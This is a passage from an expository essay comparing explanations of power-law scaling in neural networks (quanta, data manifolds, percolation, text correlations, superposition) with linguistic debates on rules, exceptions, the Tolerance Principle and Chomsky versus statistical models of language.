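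### Looking for the quanta in a language model

If quanta exist, researchers should be able to list some of them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. For each token they computed the *gradient*, which specifies how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Two tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same parts of the network, so the team sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity.

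Many of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence. Most of the others contained a single token that the model predicted for the same reason each time. Some clusters were not coherent, however, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found this way often do not correspond to skills people can interpret.

Cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the quanta. The scaling curve's exponent, α = 0.083, implies a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 and estimate its uncertainty as at least 0.2. They describe the two slopes as compatible, but this uncertainty also allows very different values of α. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to α from 0.04 to 0.44, and halving the excess loss would take about 5 times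 as many quanta at α = 0.44 but more than 30 million times as many at α = 0.04. When they applied the method to the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

### Parameter and data exponents

The quanta model also makes a more precise prediction about how the two exponents are related. The original Chinchilla study found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, which is fairly close to 0.28. A later reanalysis of the same results found 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The model then predicts 0.26 for data, and Michaud accepts in his essay that this does not match.

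The mismatch may come from the training method. With plain gradient descent, a skill needed a tenth as often produces a tenth of the signal and takes about ten times as long to learn. Adam, the usual method for language models, reduces this disadvantage by rescaling the changes to each weight. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and made rapid progress only after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the paper calls the *Domino effect*.

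If skills are learned one at a time and each takes the same time, the number learned is proportional to the number of training steps. The excess loss then falls with the same exponent α for steps as for parameters. This fits the refitted Chinchilla values better, since 0.35 and 0.37 are nearly equal. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity tasks, no setting of Adam produced exactly this result. The best settings tended to give exponents between those predicted by the quanta model and the Domino model.

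They also simulated 1,000 skills competing for a smaller number of parameters, so that learning one skill could help or hinder others. When the frequency of the k-th most common skill was proportional to 1/k, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 as the number of parameters grew. The original quanta model would give an exponent of zero for those frequencies, and would need frequencies proportional to k^(−1.34) to produce 0.34. Quite different distributions of skills can therefore produce the same scaling exponent, so measuring it does not establish how long a task's tail of rare skills is.

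### Skills that depend on other skills

The quanta model treats skills as independent, but many are not. Liu and colleagues gave a network 32-bit strings and three tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network started to learn the third task just after mastering the first two. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it, so it must have been using its answers to the first two tasks to learn the original third one.

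A frequently needed skill can be learned later than rarer ones if it depends on them. In one simulation, the most frequently needed of three skills was learned last because it required the second, which required the first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* mentions evidence that language models also learn component tasks before composite ones.

A task also has a shorter description when its skills depend on one another. Specifying which four of 32 bits the third parity uses takes about 15 bits, but if the description already includes the first two parities, it only has to add that the third combines them. If many skills in natural language are combinations of others, counting them as separate entries overstates the length of the list.

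### When text is scarce

Two 2026 papers apply the quanta model to practical questions about training. *Olmo Hybrid* uses it to argue that a network design able to express more kinds of computation learns more of the discrete tasks in language with the same number of parameters and tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues use it to predict the loss when text is scarce and models train on it repeatedly.

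The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data,

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β,

where U is the number of different tokens in the training text, E is the floor, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to results. It implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the quanta model, a small model may have no room for the extra skills, so the two quantities have to act together:

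L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text. The benefit of more text did grow with model size. The quanta formula has one fewer constant to fit than the Chinchilla formula, but its typical error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla. Adding a constant for how sharply the limit shifts from parameters to data reduced its error to 0.0080. This version also best predicted the results for 400 million tokens from those for smaller amounts.

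These models and texts are small by current standards. The better fit also supports only part of the theory, the claim that parameters and data limit the same underlying quantity. That quantity could be a number of discrete skills, but the formula would be the same if the quantity were continuous.

### A long list of short programs

In the parity task, it takes about 17 bits of information to specify which three of the 100 task bits a subtask uses. Those 17 bits and a line of code replace a table of 2^100 answers, so each quantum is a compact algorithm. The 500 subtasks together take about 8,700 bits. The researchers chose the task bits at random, so knowing some of the subtasks does not help to describe the others. Natural language might also consist of many simple skills, with no short description of the whole list.

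The list of skills in the best description would keep growing with the text, because there would always be rarer skills to add. Suppose a quantum takes 50 bits to state and saves 5 bits each time a text requires it. In a two-part code, stating it shortens the total if the text requires it more than ten times. This is the same kind of threshold as τ in the formula for data, so if the quanta are independent, the number worth stating grows as D^(1/(α+1)). A text ten times as long would have about 8.4 times as many quanta worth stating at α = 0.083, and 5.5 times as many at α = 0.35.

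This conclusion requires that the quanta do not follow from one another, which a scaling curve cannot confirm. Computers usually choose "random" bits with a pseudorandom generator, so a short seed and a few lines of code could probably generate all 500 subtasks. If the bits had been chosen by coin tosses instead, the networks would have learned the subtasks in the same order and with the same smooth average loss. Power laws can also arise without discrete skills, for example from the geometry of the data or the statistics of language.

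## Power-law scaling explained without discrete skills

The geometric explanation starts from the fact that many inputs vary continuously. If someone turns a cup slightly, thousands of pixels in a photograph of it change, but only one thing in the scene has changed. If the camera's height and the lamp's brightness can change too, the scene can vary in three ways, however many pixels the photograph has. A *data manifold* is the lower-dimensional surface, within the space of all possible inputs, on which natural inputs supposedly lie. If the right answer also varies smoothly along this surface, a network can approximate it, and a larger network can approximate it more closely.

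### Cells on a surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the scaling exponent from this idea in three steps:

1. Covering a surface of d dimensions with cells of width s takes about s^(−d) cells. If each cell uses up a fixed number of parameters, a network with N parameters can afford cells of width N^(−1/d).
2. Within a cell, the network approximates the target by a flat piece with the right value and slope. The target curves away from this piece, so the error is proportional to s².
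3. The loss is the square of the error, or s⁴. It therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

The same exponent, 4/d, applies to a language model's loss, because the excess loss grows with the square of the error when the predicted probabilities are close to the right ones. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for language models implies a d of about 53. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many for 8 dimensions and almost 10,000 times as many for 53.

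4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because some target functions are simpler than the dimension of their inputs suggests. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks on the sum of three functions, each with three inputs. The combined input had nine dimensions, but the loss fell as if it had only three, presumably because the networks could learn each function separately.

To test the formula, they measured d separately, using the distances between inputs as represented inside trained networks. On a surface with d dimensions, the chance that an input's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^(−d). This method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimates d beyond that.

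The formula worked well for networks trained to imitate other networks with random weights, and for the photographs in CIFAR-10. On three other image collections, the loss did not follow a clear power law. For a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, compared with the 53 implied by the exponent. This is consistent with the formula giving a lower limit on the exponent, but nobody could have predicted the exponent from the measured dimension. Within a single passage of text the dimension was about 7, so language may not have a single dimension.

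The figure of 53 also depends on a fit that assumes a loss floor of zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the losses of the Pythia models and found that leaving out the floor nearly halves the exponent. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, from a fit that includes a floor, implies only about 11 dimensions, even further from 90.

On this account, the target is a smooth function that the network approximates at a finite resolution, rather than a short program or a list of exceptions. Nearby inputs have similar outputs, so the network has to store few cases individually. A typical smooth function still has no short exact description, because dividing the input space into smaller regions keeps revealing new detail.

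But we cannot use the loss curve to distinguish a typical smooth function from one with a short description. The random target networks had about 370,000 weights, but they could be regenerated from a short seed and a few lines of code, as could the 500 parity subtasks. The networks that imitated them still improved along power laws.

### Labels make little difference to the exponent

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data and distinguished four regimes.

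| | Exponent as data grows | Exponent as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| The other resource is fixed and relatively scarce | 1 | 1 (in the network's width) |
| The other resource is effectively unlimited | about 4/d | about 4/d |

In the top row, the loss approaches a limit set by the scarce resource, and the remaining random variation averages out at the same rate for every task, so we can't learn anything about the target from these exponents. The bottom row is closer to how people train real networks. Bahri and colleagues show that the data and parameter exponents in this row are equal for simplified models that are linear in their parameters. The relation between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear in real image classifiers.

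They also merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories, which changed the accuracy but not the data exponent. Adding noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10 changed the exponent substantially. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the photographs than on the labels, whereas the number of exceptions in a classification task depends on the labels. The test was mild, however, because the merged categories still grouped similar things. Labels assigned at random might well have given a different result.

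### Many clusters or one surface

A task can also combine discrete skills with smooth surfaces. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. For example, one function might cover many French sentences but not a line of Python. Linked points form clusters. A point without links is an exception, because a learner can only memorise its answer.

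Brill assumes that each link occurs at random with probability p. Physicists call the study of such random clusters *percolation*, and the clusters change abruptly at a threshold value of p. Above the threshold, one cluster spans the whole grid, and well above it a single function covers nearly everything, as in the manifold account. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, and on a grid with six or more dimensions the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to 1/k². Each cluster then corresponds to a quantum, although a network learns the function within it gradually.

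At the threshold, the model predicts an exponent of 1 for the network's independent adjustable quantities and 0.5 for data. The reanalysed Chinchilla results have a data exponent of 0.37. The predicted exponent for parameters depends on how many parameters make up one adjustable quantity. Brill considers two conversions, which give 1 and 0.387. The second is close to the measured 0.35, but the match is weaker evidence for the model because there was a choice of conversions.

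Simulations agreed with the formulas, but they used a nearest-neighbour method on artificial clusters, not neural networks on natural data. Also, p is a free parameter. Brill argues that p should be near the threshold for tasks that people choose to work on, because far below it most cases are exceptions and nothing generalises, and far above it one function depends on too many dimensions. This argument about which tasks people select is plausible, but it includes no measurement of p for any of them. A task near the threshold would be a long-tailed list whose entries are smooth functions.

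### A random graph with no tail

Both the quanta model and Brill's threshold rely on a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires one. They created a graph with 8,192 nodes and placed 53,292 links between them at random, about 13 per node. A walker starts at some node and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, choosing each with equal probability. Two-layer transformers read the sequence of visited nodes and had to predict the next one.

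This task has no long tail, because all nodes come up about equally often, and so do the steps from any one node. Yet the excess loss fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

The scaling with data has a simple explanation. A program that just counted how often each node followed each other node would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D after D steps, because its estimates would become less noisy. The transformers' data exponent is 0.75, lower than the counting program's 1. The parameter exponent is harder to explain. If the networks learned equally common links one by one, the excess loss would fall linearly with the number of links learned, rather than as a power law. The manifold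 account does not seem to apply either, since the nodes are separate symbols with no obvious surface connecting them.

The target is still long, because specifying which of the 33.6 million possible links exist takes about 572,000 bits, or 10.7 bits per link. If the links are truly random, no rule can reduce this. The experiment therefore shows that a list of separate facts can produce a power law even when none of the facts is rare, but it does not show that compact targets produce power laws.

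Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards natural language in stages. They first generated text from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous token, and then from small transformers with one or two layers.

| Training text | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

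Real text gave a parameter exponent of about 0.5 under the same settings. The bigram text has nearly the same word frequencies, so Zipf's law alone cannot explain why the exponent for real text is only half as large.

### Correlations across longer stretches of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict when a reader knows more of the preceding text. If H_n is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, when the reader knows the last n tokens, then

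H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β).

A network can learn to use a distant token only if its correlation with the next one stands out from chance. In a text of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to this gives the longest useful distance,

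n* = P^(1/(2β)).

The excess loss is then the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows n* tokens, which is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)), so the predicted data exponent is γ/(2β). If β were 1, doubling the useful distance would take four times as much text.

They measured a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions matched the slopes of the loss curves well, especially for models with longer context windows.

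The formula also applies separately to each context length. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the loss by n^(−γ) and the amount of text by n^(2β), and the curves for different lengths nearly coincided. This agreement is less likely to occur by chance than one matching slope. However, they could not measure γ by counting, because long contexts hardly ever repeat, so they estimated it from the losses of trained transformers. Three network designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the tokens within n*, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

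In this account, the loss falls slowly because long-range dependencies are hard to detect, with no need to assume a list of rare skills. The account is also compatible with a compact core. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that artificial texts generated by a hierarchy of rules have the same power-law decay in uncertainty, and the rules for such a text can be short.

### Features that share dimensions

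A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens but represents each with at most a few thousand numbers. It therefore has to give different features overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how superposition affects the loss, using a small network that compresses up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstructs them.

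They could control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept roughly the m most common features and dropped the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the quanta model.

With strong overlap, the network kept all the features, and the error came from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the average square of their overlap is about 1/m, so the loss also fell as 1/m. It did so whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. (Very uneven frequencies gave a steeper fall.)

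For four families of language models, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues also found that the directions for different tokens overlap about as much as the theory expects. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, cautions that these measurements concern only the output layer and do not identify what determines the loss in the rest of the network.

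*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) goes further and argues that the exponents of large language models hardly depend on the data. It proposes a loss that falls as 1/width, as 1/depth and as 1/(training time)^(1/3). The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth, so the parameter exponent is 1/3 for networks with the best ratio of depth to width. The data exponent is also 1/3 if each training step uses new text. The Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to these predictions.

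If they are right, the task affects only the constants in front of each term, so the exponent is not evidence about the task. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It is hard to reconcile with Barkeshli and colleagues' finding that the parameter exponent fell as the text became more like real language, although their networks were much smaller and had only two layers.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) gives the tail a larger role. Its model predicts each word from the one before it, but the predictions must pass through a limited number of random dimensions, called the width. With 10,000 equally common words and plenty of text, by the paper's formula, a width of 100 removes 1 percent of the avoidable error and a width of 1,000 removes 10 percent, so the error falls linearly with width. If the words follow Zipf's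 law, the same widths remove about 34 and 63 percent.

The loss from limited width therefore does not depend on word frequencies in one model but depends on them heavily in the other. One difference is that Enoch and Dohmatob fix the word representations at random, whereas the network in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned its own and could suppress weak interference. Real language models also learn their representations but are far more complicated than either of these models.

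### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ more in their other predictions than in the shape of the average loss curve. The last column of the table, on removing rare cases from both the training and the test data, is inferred from the models rather than measured in experiments.

| Explanation | Loss on one kind of case | Parameter and data exponents | Without the rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
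| Quanta | Drops suddenly, usually for common cases first | α and α/(1 + α) | Loss soon reaches its floor |
| Manifold | Falls smoothly | Both about 4/d | Little change unless d changes |
| Clusters at the threshold | Starts to fall later for small clusters, then falls smoothly | 1 and 0.5, before conversion to parameters | Loss falls faster as data grows |
| Long-range correlations | Depends on how much context the case requires | γ/(2β) for data only | Little change unless the correlations change |
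| Strong superposition | Falls smoothly for common and rare cases alike | Both 1/3, if Liu and Gore are right | Little change |

Michaud and colleagues found both sudden drops and smooth declines in the loss on single tokens. Training several networks of each size with different random seeds would help distinguish the possible explanations. If quanta are learned in a fixed order, a given drop should occur at about the same network size for every seed, except when quanta are almost equally useful. Under superposition, the seed could affect which features interfere with one another, so the loss on single tokens might vary while the average stayed the same. The manifold account doesn't predict sudden drops, so drops that occur at different sizes for different seeds would be evidence against a fixed order of quanta but wouldn't support the manifold account.

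The relation between the exponents does not show which account is right either. The nearly equal values for Chinchilla favour the manifold account or fixed exponents of 1/3. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on real text with a more conventional setup, they found exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. The quanta model again predicts 0.26 for data and the manifold account predicts 0.35, both below the measured value.

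Removing the tail of rare events would be the most direct test of whether it matters. Enoch and Dohmatob cite earlier work in which extra data and larger models helped less when the training data lacked rare events. Every explanation predicts this if the rare events remain in the test data, because a network cannot learn events that are missing from its training data. A better test would remove them from both the training and test data. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to this when, to save computation, they dropped all pairs of tokens that occurred five times or fewer from their bigram model. This removed about three quarters of the distinct pairs, and the resulting text gave the clearest power laws in their study. However, the remaining pairs still had very uneven frequencies, and they did not compare the results with those from the full set.

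A power-law loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a target has a long tail. The curve is consistent with a long tail that someone already expects for other reasons, such as counts of rare words or facts. But the random graph produced a power law without having a long tail, and the networks with random weights produced one for targets that a few lines of code could regenerate. The curve shows how fast a kind of learner improves, which need not depend on the length of the task's shortest description.

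## Grammar rules, exceptions and statistical models of language

Linguists have studied how much of a language follows rules, which a loss curve cannot show, by writing rules down and counting the exceptions. They have argued longest about the English past tense. They agree that one rule covers about 96 percent of the verbs, but disagree about whether speakers have that rule in their heads.

Speakers must know more than a list of forms. As Kirov and Cotterell recount, children and adults readily give *wugged* as the past tense of the made-up verb *wug*. Children also go through a stage of saying *comed* for *came*. They rarely say *camed*, which adds the regular ending to the irregular form, or *pang* for *pinged*, which extends an irregular pattern to a regular verb.

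### One mechanism or two

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a neural network that turned verb stems into past tenses without any rule written into it. It represented each word as overlapping triples of sounds, and a single layer of connections linked features of the stem's triples to those of the past tense's triples. After training, it produced both *walked* and *went*, and it made some of the same errors children make.

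The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. The network did poorly on verbs it had not seen, and its triples lost information. In the Australian language Oykangand, for example, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but they contain exactly the same triples. *Slit* and *silt* have no triples in common, although they consist of the same sounds. Pinker and Prince proposed instead that a rule forms the regular past tenses, while memory holds the irregular ones and occasionally extends them by analogy.

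Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested this with made-up verbs. People readily accepted *splung* as the past tense of *spling*, which resembles existing irregular verbs, but not *nust* as the past tense of *nist*. They added *-ed* just as reliably to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as to the ordinary-sounding *plip*, whereas the 1986 network's use of the ending depended strongly on how similar a verb was to those it was trained on. McClelland and Patterson think the wider evidence counts against a symbolic rule. They argue that such a rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply regardless of a verb's sound and meaning, but studies have found gradual learning and sensitivity to both.

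Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used a network that reads and writes one sound at a time, which removes the problem with triples. They concluded that it learns the right generalisations and that its errors often resemble human ones. *Are we there yet?* (2019) reports that when the same kind of network was trained several times, its agreement with people's judgments of made-up verbs varied from run to run. Even the combined runs matched those judgments less well than an older rule-based model did. Seidenberg and Plaut had written in 2012, 25 years into the debate, that it was unclear who had won.

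The outcome barely changes the length of the task's description. A network that gets all 4,039 verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's database right computes the same function on them as a rule with a list of 168 exceptions. Judgments about forms like *splung* do change the length, because a task that includes verbs nobody has heard before also includes graded preferences among possible forms, and a rule with a list does not supply those.

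### How many exceptions a rule can have

In a two-part code, a rule is worth stating whenever it saves more bits than it takes up. The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes a different test, based on how long a speaker takes to find a word. A rule is *productive* if speakers extend it to new words. According to the *Tolerance Principle*, a rule that could apply to N words is productive if and only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

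e ≤ N / ln N.

This allows about 22 exceptions among 100 words and 145 among 1,000. The derivation compares two ways of organising memory.

1. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all N words in order of frequency, so the word ranked i takes i steps. Under Zipf's law, that word comes up with probability 1/(i × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Each word therefore adds 1/H_N to the average, which comes to N/H_N steps.
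2. With a rule, the speaker first checks a list of the e exceptions. If the exceptions follow Zipf's law too, finding one takes e/H_e steps on average. A regular word always takes e steps, because the speaker has to rule out every exception before applying the rule. The average is

(e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e.

3. The rule is productive if the second average is no larger than the first. For large N, H_N is close to the natural logarithm of N, and the two averages are equal when e is roughly N/ln N.

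With 100 words, for example, searching the full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 20 exceptions reduces this to 17.1, but a rule with 30 raises it to 23.3. English passes the test. In a collection of five million words of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular, fewer than the threshold of 147.

Yang's test is stricter than description length. For the 10,000 words in 16 classes discussed earlier, the threshold is 1,086 exceptions. With that many, the rule and its exceptions take about a quarter as many bits as the plain table. A rule with 5,000 exceptions would still take a quarter fewer bits than the table, but by Yang's test speakers would not extend it to new words. A language can therefore contain many regularities that shorten its description without being productive rules.

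The principle can also apply to parts of the vocabulary. German has five plural endings. Among 458 common nouns in speech to children, the most frequent ending, *-(e)n*, applies to 172, which leaves 286 exceptions, well above the threshold of 75. Yang argues that children then divide the nouns by gender and final sounds and apply the test again to each group, which *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) describes as a recursive search. Four of the endings become productive within their own groups, and *-s*, which only 13 of the nouns take, becomes the default for whatever is left. These small rules and their short lists of exceptions are together still much shorter than a list of all the plurals.

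Learning more words can also make a rule unproductive. English speakers say *give her a book* but not *donate her a book*. Of the 40 most common verbs that describe giving or sending, 10 do not allow this pattern, just below the threshold of 11 in Yang's table. Of the 50 most common, 16 do not, which is above the threshold of 13. This would explain why young children say things like "I delivered you pizzas" and later stop. They would then have to remember which verbs allow the pattern, or find smaller groups of verbs in which it is productive.

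### Tests of the threshold

The best evidence comes from invented languages, where researchers control every word. Schuler, Yang and Newport taught children nine new nouns, for which the formula allows four exceptions. Almost all the children extended a plural ending to other nouns when five nouns shared it and four were exceptions, but none did when three shared it and six were exceptions. Shi and Emond tested 14-month-old infants with 16 sentences, for which the threshold is 5.8 exceptions. The infants learned a word-order rule when 5 of the sentences broke it, but not when 6 did.

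These results support the formula more than the reasoning behind it. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) points out that the approximation should hold only for long lists, yet it seems to work for nine nouns. The infants in Shi and Emond's experiment also heard all 16 sentences equally often. With equal frequencies, a rule shortens the average search no matter how many exceptions there are. Even with 15 exceptions, a search would take 8.4 steps on average with the rule and 8.5 without it. Yang acknowledges that the experiments violate the derivation's assumptions and that it is unclear why the principle works as well as it does.

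Another weakness of the derivation is that it weights words inconsistently. Without a rule, it weights them by frequency, but with a rule, it weights the two groups, regular words and exceptions, by how many words each contains. If the exceptions are the most frequent words, as English irregular verbs tend to be, they stay at the top of the list and regular words take fewer steps than before, so a rule always saves time. If the exceptions are the rarest words, they are still searched before common regular words, and a rule can add time even when the number of exceptions is below the threshold. Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, also found that the result depends on which words are the exceptions.

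Ma and colleagues then looked at recordings of eight children up to the first error of the *comed* type, which shows that a child has the rule. Only one child had few enough irregular verbs to meet the threshold. Another child, Adam, had used 306 verbs, 62 of them irregular, which is above the threshold of 53.5. This evidence is weak, as Ma and colleagues say, because recordings capture only a fraction of a child's vocabulary. Small samples also contain too many common verbs, which are often irregular.

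Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, looked for the threshold in BabyBERTa, a small language model designed for child-sized amounts of text. They built sentences from 10,000 invented words, with three words followed by the same three in another order. The order was ABC-BAC in sentences that followed the rule and ABC-ACB in exceptions. The model often learned the rule with more exceptions than the formula allows, and in six statistical tests its accuracy did not drop significantly at the threshold. However, accuracy only measured whether the model preferred the rule to a third order it had never seen (ABC-CAB), so a high score does not show that it treated the rule as the default. The model also needed at least 2,000 sentences, each repeated ten times, to learn anything, while the infants needed 16. If the threshold is real, it may be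 a property of how children learn rather than of rules in general.

### Core and periphery

Whole grammars raise the same problem as verb endings. In lectures published in 1981, Noam Chomsky divided a language into a *core* and a *periphery*. The core follows from principles that all human languages share, together with a few settings called parameters. One parameter determines whether speakers can leave out the subject pronoun, as in Spanish *tengo hambre* (literally "have hunger"). The periphery contains irregular forms, idioms, borrowings and remnants of older grammar.

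If this is right, the core is very compact. Twenty yes-or-no parameters could distinguish about a million languages, so each language would need only 20 bits in addition to the shared principles. Linguists have never agreed on a list of parameters, though. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, objects that English speakers leave out pronouns too, as in *Hope to see you soon*. A single setting does not explain when they can do this.

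*Construction grammar*, which the linguist Charles Fillmore and others developed in the 1980s, treats the periphery as the normal case. A *construction* is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning. It can be a word, a fixed idiom such as *kick the bucket*, a partly fixed pattern such as *the bigger, the better*, or something as general as a verb followed by two objects. In 1988 Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor showed that the phrase *let alone*, as in *she can't boil an egg, let alone cook dinner*, has detailed rules that do not follow from the general rules of English. Construction grammarians argue that learners who can pick up thousands of such patterns could learn the general ones in the same way, so a separate core is unnecessary.

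Partial patterns can save a lot of space. If 500 comparatives fit each slot of *the bigger, the better*, one entry covers 250,000 phrases, though many of them would be odd. An entry for *kick the bucket* covers only that phrase and its inflected forms. Both approaches have to store the idiom, so they could lead to descriptions of similar length. They differ on how much of the grammar consists of partial patterns, and on whether a few principles could replace most of them.

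Some evidence for item-by-item learning comes from young children, who use many nouns with *a* but not with *the*, or the reverse. Yang (2010), in *Who's Afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, replies that this evidence lacks statistical support. Most nouns are rare, so even a child with a fully general rule would use many of them only once in a recording, and therefore with only one of the two words. Missing combinations in a small sample are therefore poor evidence that the child lacks a general rule.

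### Two targets and two measures of success

The dispute between Chomsky and statistical modellers conflates three questions that could have different answers. The first is whether *syntax*, the system for combining words into sentences, is compact. The second is whether *usage*, what people say and how often, is compact. The third is whether a program that predicts usage explains anything about language.

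A theory of syntax, in the traditional sense, specifies which strings of words are sentences, while a model of usage assigns each string a probability. Chomsky's best-known example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* (1957), shows the difference. It is grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order, but nobody had any reason to say it.

A short rule of syntax can cover cases that no table of word sequences could. Chomsky noted that *she never, ever, ever fiddles with it* requires *fiddles* however often the speaker repeats *ever*. A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't take *she* into account once there are enough repetitions. Norvig notes that using even two preceding words takes a table of 10^15 probabilities if the vocabulary has 100,000 words. He accepts Chomsky's objection only against this kind of model. Other probabilistic models use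 grammatical structure and can handle such sentences.

In 2019, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi roughly estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, including about 12 million for word meanings and only about 700 for syntax. The syntax figure depends heavily on what counts as syntax. If *let alone* and thousands of similar patterns are included, 700 bits is far too low.

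Chomsky never aimed to predict text. Hunter explains in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) that linguistic theory since at least 1965 has sought a precise definition of "possible human language", meaning a language that a typically developing child can acquire. Such a theory should explain why children can learn Japanese or Swahili from limited experience, and why no known language forms questions by reversing the word order. A perfect record of what English speakers say next would explain neither fact. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that statistical work had adopted a novel notion of success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He often draws a comparison with physics, as in a 2010 lecture discussed in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, arguing that physicists learned more from idealised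 experiments than they would have from predicting what passes by a window.

Norvig replies that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that a theory which ignores what people say can be simple but wrong. Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb without an object, but he found the sentence *It quaked her bowels*. A grammar that only sorts strings into sentences and non-sentences must either reject this one or accept a great many others, while a probabilistic model can treat it as rare. He also tested Chomsky's example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, on a simple model trained on books published between 1800 and 1954. The model gave the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order, although neither string had appeared in print.

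He grants that equally accurate descriptions can differ in how much insight they give. His example is the number of handshakes among n Supreme Court justices if each shakes hands with every other. The formula n(n − 1)/2 and a table for 0 to 9 justices give the same answers for a court of up to nine. But unlike the table, the formula also gives the answer if Congress adds a tenth justice, and it helps with other problems about pairs.

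In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a similar split in his own field. One culture assumes that a fairly simple process produced the data and tries to estimate it. The other treats the process as complex and unknown, and accepts any function that predicts new data well, even if the function reveals nothing about the process. Norvig places Chomsky's objections in this context. But good predictions do not prove the second culture's assumption that the process is complex, so the process may still have a short description.

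### Counting what people say

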